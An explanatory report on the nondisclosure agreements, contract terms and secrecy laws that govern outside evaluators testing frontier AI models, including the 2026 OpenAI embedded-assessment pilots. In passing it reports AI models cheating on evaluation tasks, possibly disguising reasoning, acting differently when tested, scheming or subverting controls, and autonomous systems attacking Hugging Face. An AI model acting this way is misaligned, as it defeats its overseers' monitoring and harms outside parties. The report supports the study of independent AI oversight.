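# Nondisclosure agreements and statutory duties for outside evaluators of AI models before release

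## Outside testing before release and two ways of binding the tester

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing an AI model before its release to the public. The developer, the company that trained the model, does most of this testing itself. Some developers also let outside evaluators, people or organisations they do not employ, look for dangerous abilities such as helping to make biological weapons or breaking into computer networks. According to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, outside evaluators may check the developer's own tests, run tests of their own design, or supply expertise that the developer lacks.

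Developers usually invite outside evaluators to test their models under a contract that includes a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), the evaluator's promise to keep specified information secret. Legislatures have long imposed statutory duties on the outside examiners of banks, nuclear plants and slaughterhouses. A statutory duty is an obligation set by legislation that the parties cannot remove by agreement unless the law allows it. Whether AI evaluators need a similar legal status or only better contracts is an open question.

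### From checkpoint to report

A test begins when the evaluator gets access to a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from a particular point in its training. The evaluator seldom receives the file itself. The developer typically provides an interface to the model, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Black-box access lets the tester only send inputs and read outputs, while white-box access also lets the tester see the model's internal values.

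The American nonprofit METR published a timeline of one such test, of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. OpenAI supplied an early checkpoint on 4 November and, a day later, a version that showed the model's written reasoning. METR sent OpenAI questions about how it had trained the model and what it knew about the model's abilities. OpenAI provided a newer checkpoint on 7 November and answered the most critical questions on 10 November. On 11 November it told METR to treat the newer checkpoint as final. On 12 November it warned that a bug might have affected the results and said METR should ideally rerun the tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November.

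METR had the model attempt 170 tasks, mostly in software, for which it had estimates of how long each takes a person, mostly from timing contractors. It fitted a curve to the successes and failures to find the model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. This was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating; staff read them, confirmed 14 and scored those as failures. METR also ran the model inside different supporting software to see whether another set-up would draw out more ability, which is part of what evaluators call elicitation. On some points, such as whether training had pushed the model to disguise its reasoning, METR relied on OpenAI's assurances without verifying them.

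The result depends a good deal on judgment. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, its estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust. Either number alone would have misled readers, so it matters who controls the wording of the report as well as who runs the test.

### The evaluators

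METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, incorporated in Delaware, according to its *Privacy Notice*. It relies on donations from foundations and individuals, and its supporters include the British government's AI Security Institute. It also has income from a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, but it makes heavy use of free access to their models.

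Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for scheming (a model covertly pursuing a goal other than the one its users gave it), used to operate under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends a project its legal status. In January 2026 it announced its move to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). Venture investors funded its new product arm, while philanthropy still supports some of its research. Apollo is offering its monitoring tools for AI agents first to companies at the frontier of building or using such agents, so its future customers may include developers whose models it tests. It has reserved board seats for directors independent of the company and its funders.

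Transluce is a nonprofit research laboratory, founded in 2024 with philanthropic money, that builds tools for examining how AI systems behave.

OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the results.

Two government bodies do similar work at public expense. Britain's AI Security Institute started building its testing team in November 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It does not certify models as safe, and it withholds some results because they contain sensitive material. In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had kept from the public, according to The Star's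 *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Department of Commerce. It was also called an AI Safety Institute until 2025.

### Early history

In 2022 and 2023 OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, early access to several versions of GPT-4. The testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks), and they never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and solve problems better. The same team tested Anthropic's Claude. METR later objected to this work being called an audit. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the tests were informal pilots under NDA, the testers had no right or responsibility to share their findings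 outside the companies, and nobody had formally committed to using the findings in release decisions. In early 2024 Google gave several outside groups some weeks with a checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro. But in May 2024 a blogger who tracked the companies' safety practices complained that developers made little use of outside evaluators, and that METR appeared to have had no special access since the first half of 2023. This has since changed. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists eleven evaluations from August 2024 to September 2026 as partnerships with developers, though some of the reports appeared after the model's release. In 2026 METR also did one embedded assessment at Anthropic and, with Redwood Research, another at OpenAI. In these assessments, outsiders work inside the developer with access to its internal systems, staff and documents.

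### Why developers ask for secrecy

Developers require NDAs partly because of trade-secret law. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors lack it, and the law protects it only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer that showed its training methods to outsiders without an NDA could weaken its claim against anyone who later copied those methods. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises giving assessors only the information they need and protecting training data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

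Outside testing also poses security risks. Testers often need a version of the model without its safeguards, because refusals would hide what it can do. That version would also answer dangerous requests from anyone malicious who gained access to it. Assessments inside a company increase the risk, because a description of how the developer confines its own AI agents could help an attacker.

Even the existence of an unreleased product may be worth protecting. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes giving each non-public model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and letting only the researchers on that evaluation read its output. METR warns its staff that they can give information away by betting on public prediction markets or, through elimination, by confirming that they do *not* have access to some model.

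Some motives for secrecy have less to do with safety or competition. Charnock and colleagues point out that developers may fear damage to their reputation, and that internal documents may become subject to compelled disclosure once shared with an outsider. Few evaluators object to secrecy itself, and METR considers it very reasonable for a developer to check a report for accidental leaks. The main issue is whether the secrecy covers only technical details or also the evaluator's conclusions about risk.

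### How a nondisclosure agreement works

An NDA is a contract, so it binds only those who agree to it. The evaluator signs and must then ensure that its staff comply. Most of the obligations fall on the evaluator rather than the developer.

The agreement's definition of confidential information can extend well beyond what the developer hands over. In contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, it includes the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement. NDAs usually exclude information that is already public, that the evaluator already had, or that the evaluator lawfully got from someone else.

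If the evaluator breaks the promise, the developer can sue. The usual remedies are damages, which compensate for the loss, and an injunction, which orders the evaluator to stop the disclosure or not to repeat it. If the information is a trade secret, the developer may also have a claim under trade-secret law. The developer can also decline to invite the evaluator back, which is cheaper and doesn't require a court. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who depend on a developer for future work have a reason to soften their findings.

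Most NDAs make an exception for disclosure that a law or a court requires. The evaluator must usually still try to limit what it reveals and give the developer a chance to seek confidential treatment. If no law or court requires a report, the NDA still binds an evaluator who finds something alarming and thinks a regulator ought to know, unless a whistleblowing law protects the disclosure.

An NDA also does not give an evaluator a right of access to a model. It governs information the developer has shared but does not require the developer to share any. The parties can add a promise of access to the same contract, and the evaluator could then sue if the developer broke it, but the developer can still refuse to sign another such contract.

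### How a statutory duty works

Without either party's signature, a statute can require the developer to let the examiner in and require the examiner to keep secrets, stay independent and report dangers. An NDA lacks the right of access, which is a legal power to require information or entry that the developer may not refuse. For example, Charnock and colleagues write that an American meat plant may not slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present. The plant's owner cannot end this arrangement by letting a contract lapse.

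Contracts and statutes also differ in who enforces them. The injured party sues over a breach of contract, whereas a public authority enforces a statute and can fine a company, suspend its licence or, for some offences, prosecute, often without having to prove that anyone lost money. The tester can face these penalties too, and official secrecy laws can make a leak a crime. A tester with legal status may therefore have more access but less freedom to speak.

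A statute can also contain a disclosure gateway, a provision that lets people give confidential information to a named recipient, such as a regulator, without breach of duty. A gateway protects an evaluator who chooses to report to that recipient, while the compelled-disclosure exception in an NDA helps only an evaluator who has to disclose. A gateway normally does not permit disclosure to the public.

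A statute appeals to those who distrust voluntary access mainly because a developer cannot undo it by changing its mind. The main drawback of this permanence is that evaluators cannot quickly rewrite the statute when their methods change. METR says outright that its tests under NDA are not robust formal oversight, but it still supports trying out forms of evaluation "without the additional friction of a formalized oversight relationship".

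In practice, statutes and contracts work together. Illinois's SB 315 (2026), for example, requires large developers to retain an outside auditor every year. This kind of duty falls on the developer and gives no particular evaluator a right to the job. A contract may still determine what the chosen auditor can see and disclose.

### Six questions for comparing arrangements

A law can leave the important terms to a contract, and a contract can include generous terms, so comparing arrangements by their terms is more useful than comparing them by their legal form.

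1. Who grants access? The answer may be the developer, case by case; a contract signed in advance; or a law. It also matters what happens when the developer refuses a request. Charnock and colleagues would have it give the evaluator a specific reason.
2. For how long? The embedded assessment at OpenAI took six days instead of the planned two because the company agreed to further visits after reading early versions of the report. It could have declined.
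3. Who controls publication? Under publication review, the developer sees a report before it appears and may ask for or require changes. A redaction right is the right to have specified information removed. Some arrangements also give the evaluator a right to disclose limits, meaning that it may say publicly what the developer withheld or cut, and how that affects the conclusions.
4. Who else may be told? Some findings are too dangerous to publish and too serious to leave with the team that built the model. An agreement can let the evaluator take them to the developer's board or to a government body. METR's report on its work at Anthropic describes no formal procedure of this kind.
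5. What punishes a breach? This applies to both sides. A contract can expose an evaluator to a lawsuit for a careless sentence and attach no consequence to a developer's delivering the checkpoint a week late.
6. What protects the tester? Good-faith testing can look like an attack, because it involves trying to break safeguards. A safe harbour is a promise by the developer not to take legal action over such work within an agreed scope. It does not by itself stop the developer from choosing a more agreeable evaluator next time.

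## What the published agreements with private testers say

Most of the full contracts between developers and private evaluators are unpublished, partly because such contracts can make their own terms confidential. OpenAI has released excerpts from some of its contracts, and both developers and evaluators have described terms in blog posts, survey answers and reports. The evidence is therefore limited to what each side has chosen to disclose, and even an accurate summary can omit the clause that would decide a dispute.

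### Contract wording that OpenAI released

OpenAI appended excerpts from its agreements to its November 2025 post on external testing. They come from at least two forms, since one uses the term "Supplier" for the tester and the other uses the terms "Receiving Party" and "Researcher".

The supplier form lets the tester use its own work in research and academic publications, provided the use is not commercial and does not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission. This confidentiality rule alone would cover most findings, because it extends to the tester's own work product. The tester must also submit the text to OpenAI and get written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI says it reviews the text to check confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause does not limit the review to those grounds, and the excerpt sets no deadline for an answer.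 As written, the clause would let OpenAI block a report because it disliked the conclusion, though a court might find an implied duty to act in good faith.

The other form is less restrictive. Confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential as long as they remain trade secrets. Testers also do not need OpenAI's approval to include results from a generally available version of the model in a noncommercial research publication, but they still need it for results from versions never released to the public.

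Testers often begin with one of those unreleased versions, as METR did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Under a clause like this one, a tester could publish findings about the released version but would need permission to describe an earlier checkpoint. If the checkpoint behaved alarmingly and further training removed or hid the behaviour, OpenAI could block publication of the comparison for two years. Few people would still be using the model by then.

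### What developers told the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, surveyed developers about their outside testing. OpenAI answered in July 2025 that it had worked with METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British institutes, and that assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates.

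OpenAI gave more detailed answers about publication in a later edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, which covered GPT-5 and its rivals. Anyone who independently tests a model after its release may publish without asking. Work done before deployment falls under an NDA, and evaluators need OpenAI's approval to publish it. OpenAI also makes the final decision on what goes into its system card, the safety document it publishes with a model. It first shows evaluators its summary of their findings so they can confirm the facts.

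Anthropic and xAI said that evaluators may publish after the company reviews and possibly redacts their work. The Chinese developer Z.ai said that evaluators may publish without approval once the model is released. Google DeepMind did not name its evaluators, who chose their own methods and gave the company their analyses and raw data. The company's own experts then rated the severity of the model's outputs and wrote the reports. Google DeepMind's entry mentions no right for the evaluators to publish. The index found no information for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

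The longest continuous access that any one evaluator had received was two to three weeks at OpenAI, three to five weeks at Google DeepMind, and more than five weeks at xAI, according to the companies.

The companies provided all of this information themselves, and some of their answers are too general to establish much. "Company review/possible redaction" could mean that a developer may remove trade secrets from a report, or that it may block publication. OpenAI's added remark about prior approval makes clear that it could block publication. The answers from Anthropic and xAI don't show whether they could too.

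The survey also asked when outside testing ended. xAI said it ended before the model went into broad use inside the company, while OpenAI said it ended afterwards. Testing that ends after employees have started using a model can inform the public release, but it comes too late to prevent harm inside the company.

### From the finished model to the company's own workings

In 2026, companies' internal use of their own models became the main argument for a different kind of agreement. That summer, news broke that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo added that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model,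 for example on whether its monitoring covers every internal use. A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested.

Some developers had already agreed to broader terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote each company a private report, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. According to this description, the companies had approval over particular facts but not over METR's conclusions. This is narrower than the approval in OpenAI's 2025 contracts, which covered whole publications.

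In September 2026 the leaders of several companies called for embedded evaluators. Anthropic pledged to give these evaluators the access an employee has. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same for OpenAI, and his phrase "employee-like access" became the standard for judging what followed.

Ten days later OpenAI published a document on what it wants from outside safety assessors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the document names four areas of work and seven principles for carrying it out. Much of it concerns safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity, made up of specific claims that evidence can test. OpenAI wants several assessors to examine different parts of its safety cases, according to their expertise. They would check whether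 the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the stated conditions, and whether the training methods reward deception. OpenAI also wants assessors to attack its safeguards with "grey box" access, a level between black-box and white-box.

The principles give developers time to fix the problems found before a report appears, and let them request redactions. Security researchers have long worked this way, because a published flaw helps attackers until someone repairs it. The same reasoning applies to a method for getting past a model's safeguards, but less well to a finding that a safety case is unsound. Nobody can exploit that finding directly, and delaying it would mostly spare the company embarrassment while the model stays in use. Whether a delay is justified therefore depends largely on how long it lasts and which findings it covers.

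### The OpenAI pilots of November 2026

*Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) lists OpenAI's first embedded assessors as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. The announcement includes common protocols on subjects such as dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and publication, but each assessor has its own job and terms.

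Transluce will judge the scope and quality of tests that OpenAI already runs during post-training, the later stage in which it shapes a model's behaviour. These tests check for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a good score by cheating).

Apollo is looking for subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment or the controls on it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four claims Apollo will assess: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. This follows the design in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which the evaluator tries to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. Testing such claims requires extensive access. A single transcript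 could refute the claim that no model has attempted subversion, but to confirm it, Apollo would need to see nearly everything the models have done.

METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It will look for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, in which METR would test how well OpenAI's monitors catch bad behaviour.

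Goodfire's researchers will use the company's tools on the internals of OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug training runs. Their main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings as the work goes on. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and the description supports him, since Goodfire is mainly there to improve OpenAI's safety work rather than to judge it as the other three are.

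### Access and staff

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest statement of terms. Transluce staff will work on site for six weeks from early December 2026. They will have privileged access to "a handful" of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and may read the models' raw chains of thought. They may also read selected alignment evaluations, many transcripts from past training and testing, and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases. They can run some of their own tests.

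Transluce can ask for more as it goes along, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Charnock and colleagues recommend a duty to give reasons for a refusal, but Transluce's list doesn't include one. The list does include a right to disclose limits, and Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. The threat of a published refusal gives OpenAI some reason to say yes, but the report comes only after the refusal and does the company little harm if few people read it.

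Each member of Transluce's embedded team also needs OpenAI's approval. OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Any company would want such checks on visitors to its most sensitive systems, but a developer could also use this veto to keep out a researcher who has criticised it, and the stated grounds are broad enough to make this hard to prove.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months, under "scoped rules of access". In the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data, records of interventions in training, and behaviour that its monitors flagged. It will also make researchers available to explain the context.

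NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This makes them a poor channel for an employee who wants to raise a worry without management knowing who raised it.

METR has access to one training run. It may sample checkpoints, records of what the model did in training and testing, and the logs of OpenAI's misalignment monitoring. Within the agreed access and resources, METR sets its own priorities and can revise its searches and experiments as it learns more.

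### Publication

Transluce has editorial control over its report, which is a clear improvement on the written approval required in OpenAI's 2025 excerpts. But OpenAI receives the report before release and may request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Nearly everything an embedded team learns is non-public, so this category hardly limits what OpenAI can ask to redact. Transluce may say publicly if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It is unclear from Transluce's summary who decides if Transluce thinks a requested redaction is unjustified.

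The second restriction bars Transluce from publishing any results on internal-only models. OpenAI is granting access to at least one such model, and the case for embedding evaluators rests largely on the danger from models a company uses before release. If Transluce's most worrying result came from that model, the public report would have to leave it out.

That result would still reach one body outside OpenAI's management, because Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could press the company to act, but it is part of OpenAI's governance, and Transluce's terms do not oblige the committee to tell anyone else.

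Apollo will publish two reports, one on the incentives in training and the other on evaluations, internal deployment and detectability. Each will give its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions Apollo could not assess. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This is narrower than the wording Transluce reports. Its effect depends on how honestly OpenAI states its reasons, because an unfavourable finding will usually rest on confidential evidence. The terms expressly let OpenAI ask for the removal of evidence behind a conclusion, so a reader could see that Apollo reached a damaging conclusion without seeing why. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

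Another clause bars Apollo from publishing information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees misremember things and speak loosely, and they may talk more openly if a stray remark cannot end up in a public report. But an employee's account is most valuable when no document records the same fact, and in those cases OpenAI can keep the substance out of the report by declining to confirm it.

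Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions of its work "meta-transparency" and says OpenAI's acceptance of it was an essential part of the pilot. Under OpenAI's 2025 contract wording, an evaluator would have needed permission even to describe the agreement.

METR's and Goodfire's publication terms are less detailed. OpenAI told NPR that the assessors will be able to publish after it redacts confidential information.

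### Disputes and money

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree over access, redactions or other conditions, Transluce first raises the matter with its point of contact at OpenAI. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and may approach the committee directly if the other steps fail. Transluce does not say that the committee can overrule management. Because Transluce has only six weeks on site, a dispute over access could outlast the pilot.

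Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI, which covers the cost of computing and provides devices and a workspace. METR's own policy also rules out payment. OpenAI is providing Apollo with tools and computing power. The best guide on fees for Apollo and Goodfire is OpenAI's general offer to pay its assessors.

An evaluator can have financial interests in a developer beyond its fees. OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that has been in takeover talks with a developer is still an awkward choice to evaluate that developer's models.

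### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Critics objected to the pilots within days. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem really able to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. She argued that conversations with staff show outsiders their blind spots. An assessor with a fixed list of documents and contacts has to know roughly what to ask for, while an employee can overhear a problem or come across it in a chat.

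Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed in October, made a similar case. He had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He argued that embedded auditing can achieve its aims only if auditors get employee-level access, rather than being hired for a specific job. He called Altman's September post an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to walk back quietly.

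OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen these relationships over time and share what it learns. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, wrote that the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for assessing its key safety claims.

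The critics are right that the pilots do not match Altman's words. Transluce, one of the assessors, states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It is less clear whether the pilots are a first step or a retreat. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up in early 2027 with a more complete assessment and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them and he thinks the partners are credible. But he is worried because OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises by AI companies, and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

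The effect on Apollo's work may already be visible. Apollo says that OpenAI narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), published on 4 December. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from determining definitively whether models might act against users and whether safeguards would detect it. The disclosure terms did some good by allowing Apollo to say this publicly less than three weeks after the announcement, but they did not give it more access.

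### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

OpenAI's point about missing standards is only partly true. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, had issued AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*) on 4 December 2025. On its *Governance* page, Transluce describes AEF-1 as a standard and checklist, and says that it founded and chairs the forum. AEF-1 covers outside evaluations in general, not embedded ones specifically.

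One of AEF-1's conditions is that evaluators obtain sufficient access and resources. SecureBio, which helped write the standard and tests whether models could help someone cause a biological disaster, meets this condition by testing pre-release versions as close as possible to the public release, with the same tools and reasoning settings. Evaluators can also use the standard as a format for disclosure. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot, so that readers can see where those conditions fell short.

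AEF-1 also has rules on conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that its check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In his reading, AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose ownership by a competitor of the developer but does not expressly forbid control by one. He also reads it as letting donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his hypothetical example, an evaluator gives his shares in a developer to his sister and sets up a testing organisation with money from their father, an investor in the same developer. During the evaluation, the sister offers him a job at four times his salary.

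Bak-Coleman's most serious objection is that AEF-1 cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of future access. The pilots have the same weakness. Transluce hopes for deeper access in 2027, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it after seeing the first report. OpenAI's protocols include a section on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", presumably waiting times before a person may move between evaluator and developer. Those could address his complaint about job offers, but they would not reduce an organisation's wish to be invited back.

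For embedded work, the AI Evaluator Forum has asked for conditions beyond those in AEF-1. More than 100 people, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed its open letter of 18 September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. The letter cites AEF-1 as one example of how to codify such conditions and says far more work is necessary.

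The pilots meet some of the letter's conditions. OpenAI chose several organisations with different expertise. Transluce keeps editorial control and takes no payment, so its earnings don't depend on its findings. It can reach a board committee, but under the letter's conditions this communication should be "prompt and unfiltered", and Transluce's procedure starts with lower levels of the company.

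The pilots fall short of the letter's proposal on redaction. The letter would allow only a time-limited redaction process to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. Transluce's agreement covers non-public information in general and adds the ban on results from internal-only models.

The letter also asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Transluce lists no protection against such lawsuits among its terms with OpenAI. It refused payment, which helps with the funding concern because OpenAI has no fee to withdraw.

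The widest gap is in access. The AI Evaluator Forum wants embedded evaluators to see what the developer's own senior risk assessors see, except for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties, and to speak to relevant staff one-on-one. None of the outside assessors has this much access, and the forum cannot require developers to grant it. Its letter links to three early adopters of its AEF-1 standard, Transluce, METR and SecureBio, and all three are evaluators. An evaluator can refuse work that fails the standard or publish the shortfall, but a developer that has not adopted the standard has no obligations under it.

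### The agreements compared

The table compares OpenAI's 2025 contract wording and three of the pilots on the six questions. It omits Goodfire because that company's work mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers.

| Question | OpenAI's contract excerpts (2025) | Transluce pilot | Apollo pilot | METR pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants access? | OpenAI, for each test | OpenAI, which also decides on further requests and approves staff | OpenAI, within a set scope and with a list of approved employees | OpenAI, for one training run |
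| For how long? | No period in the excerpts; OpenAI separately reported a maximum of two to three weeks | Six weeks | Four months | First phase covers the one run |
| Who controls publication? | OpenAI approves in writing, with an exception in one form for released versions | Transluce, subject to redactions and a ban on results from internal-only models | Apollo, subject to redactions and to attestation of what employees say | METR may publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
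| Who else may be told? | Those to whom a law or court requires disclosure | OpenAI's executives and the board's safety committee, which gets the unredacted findings | OpenAI's protocols include dispute resolution | OpenAI's protocols include dispute resolution |
| What punishes a breach? | Ordinary contract remedies | Ordinary contract remedies; Transluce can also publicise refusals | Ordinary contract remedies; Apollo can also publicise a refused attestation | Ordinary contract remedies |
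| What protects the tester? | A two-year limit on secrecy in one form, except for trade secrets | Editorial control, a route to the board committee and the right to disclose limits | No redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and the right to disclose limits | Freedom to set priorities within the agreed scope |

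## Government institutes: secrecy by law, access by agreement

Private testers must keep developers' information secret because they signed a contract. Staff at the American and British government institutes are public officials, and criminal law punishes some leaks by officials regardless of what they have signed. Neither institute has a statutory power to demand access to a model, so both rely on voluntary agreements with developers, and little of the text of those agreements is public.

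### The agreements

The American institute made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. These memoranda of understanding gave it access to major new models before and after release. It has since renegotiated the agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. By October the institute was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

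NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, lists the agreements' purposes as testing before and after release, research, and keeping the government informed about AI abilities and international competition. The institute had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models not yet released. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from across government may take part. The announcement gives no minimum testing period and does not mention confidentiality or publication. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website on the three new agreements without explanation, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the news outlet Transformer.

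Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created a second channel. A developer may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order makes this access subject to "nondisclosure requirements", in addition to the criminal law that already applies to officials. The White House finalised the detailed framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

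Less is known about the British institute's terms. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) calls the company's agreements with both institutes voluntary and describes the British work in some detail, but leaves out the contractual terms. Such terms usually go unpublished, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

### Secrecy law in the United States

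The main American statute is the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905). It bars federal officers and employees, under criminal penalty, from disclosing a company's trade secrets, or information about its processes or operations, without legal authority. It expressly covers what officials learn from their agency's examinations, so it can apply to model testing. Offenders face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must lose their jobs.

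For a developer, section 1905 has an advantage over an NDA with a single organisation because it already binds any evaluators the institute brings in from other federal agencies. But in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that companies have no right to sue to enforce section 1905, though they can ask a court to set aside an agency's decision to release their information.

Giving documents to a federal agency also creates a risk that giving them to a private tester does not, because anyone can request the agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that is "obtained from a person and privileged or confidential". In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private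 and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A testing agreement can supply this assurance and so help the documents qualify for the exemption.

The exemption fits a developer's documents better than test scores the agency produced itself. Another statute may fill this gap by letting an agency protect commercially sensitive results for up to five years. It covers cooperative research and development agreements, under which federal laboratories often work with companies. NIST's announcement does not specify whether the testing agreements take this form.

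### Secrecy law in Britain

Britain has no general equivalent of section 1905. The Official Secrets Act 1989 applies to civil servants and government contractors, but it covers only disclosures about certain subjects, chiefly security and intelligence, defence, international relations and crime. For most officials, the prosecution must usually show that the disclosure was damaging or likely to be. The maximum sentence is two years.

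The Act would seldom cover a developer's training method, but it might cover a working technique for getting a model to help with a cyberattack, because it applies to information whose release would be likely to lead to an offence. It also covers confidential information from another state, which could include test results shared by the American institute.

British officials must protect ordinary commercial secrets mostly because of the civil duty of confidence and the terms of their employment. A developer can sue over a breach of confidence, much as it could under an NDA. So for the information that developers most want to keep from competitors, British officials are in a position closer to that of private testers than American officials are.

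The Freedom of Information Act 2000 has two main exemptions for this kind of material. Section 41 covers information that a public body obtained from someone else, if that person could sue for breach of confidence over its release. Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm commercial interests, including information the public body created itself. Under section 43, the body may withhold information only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

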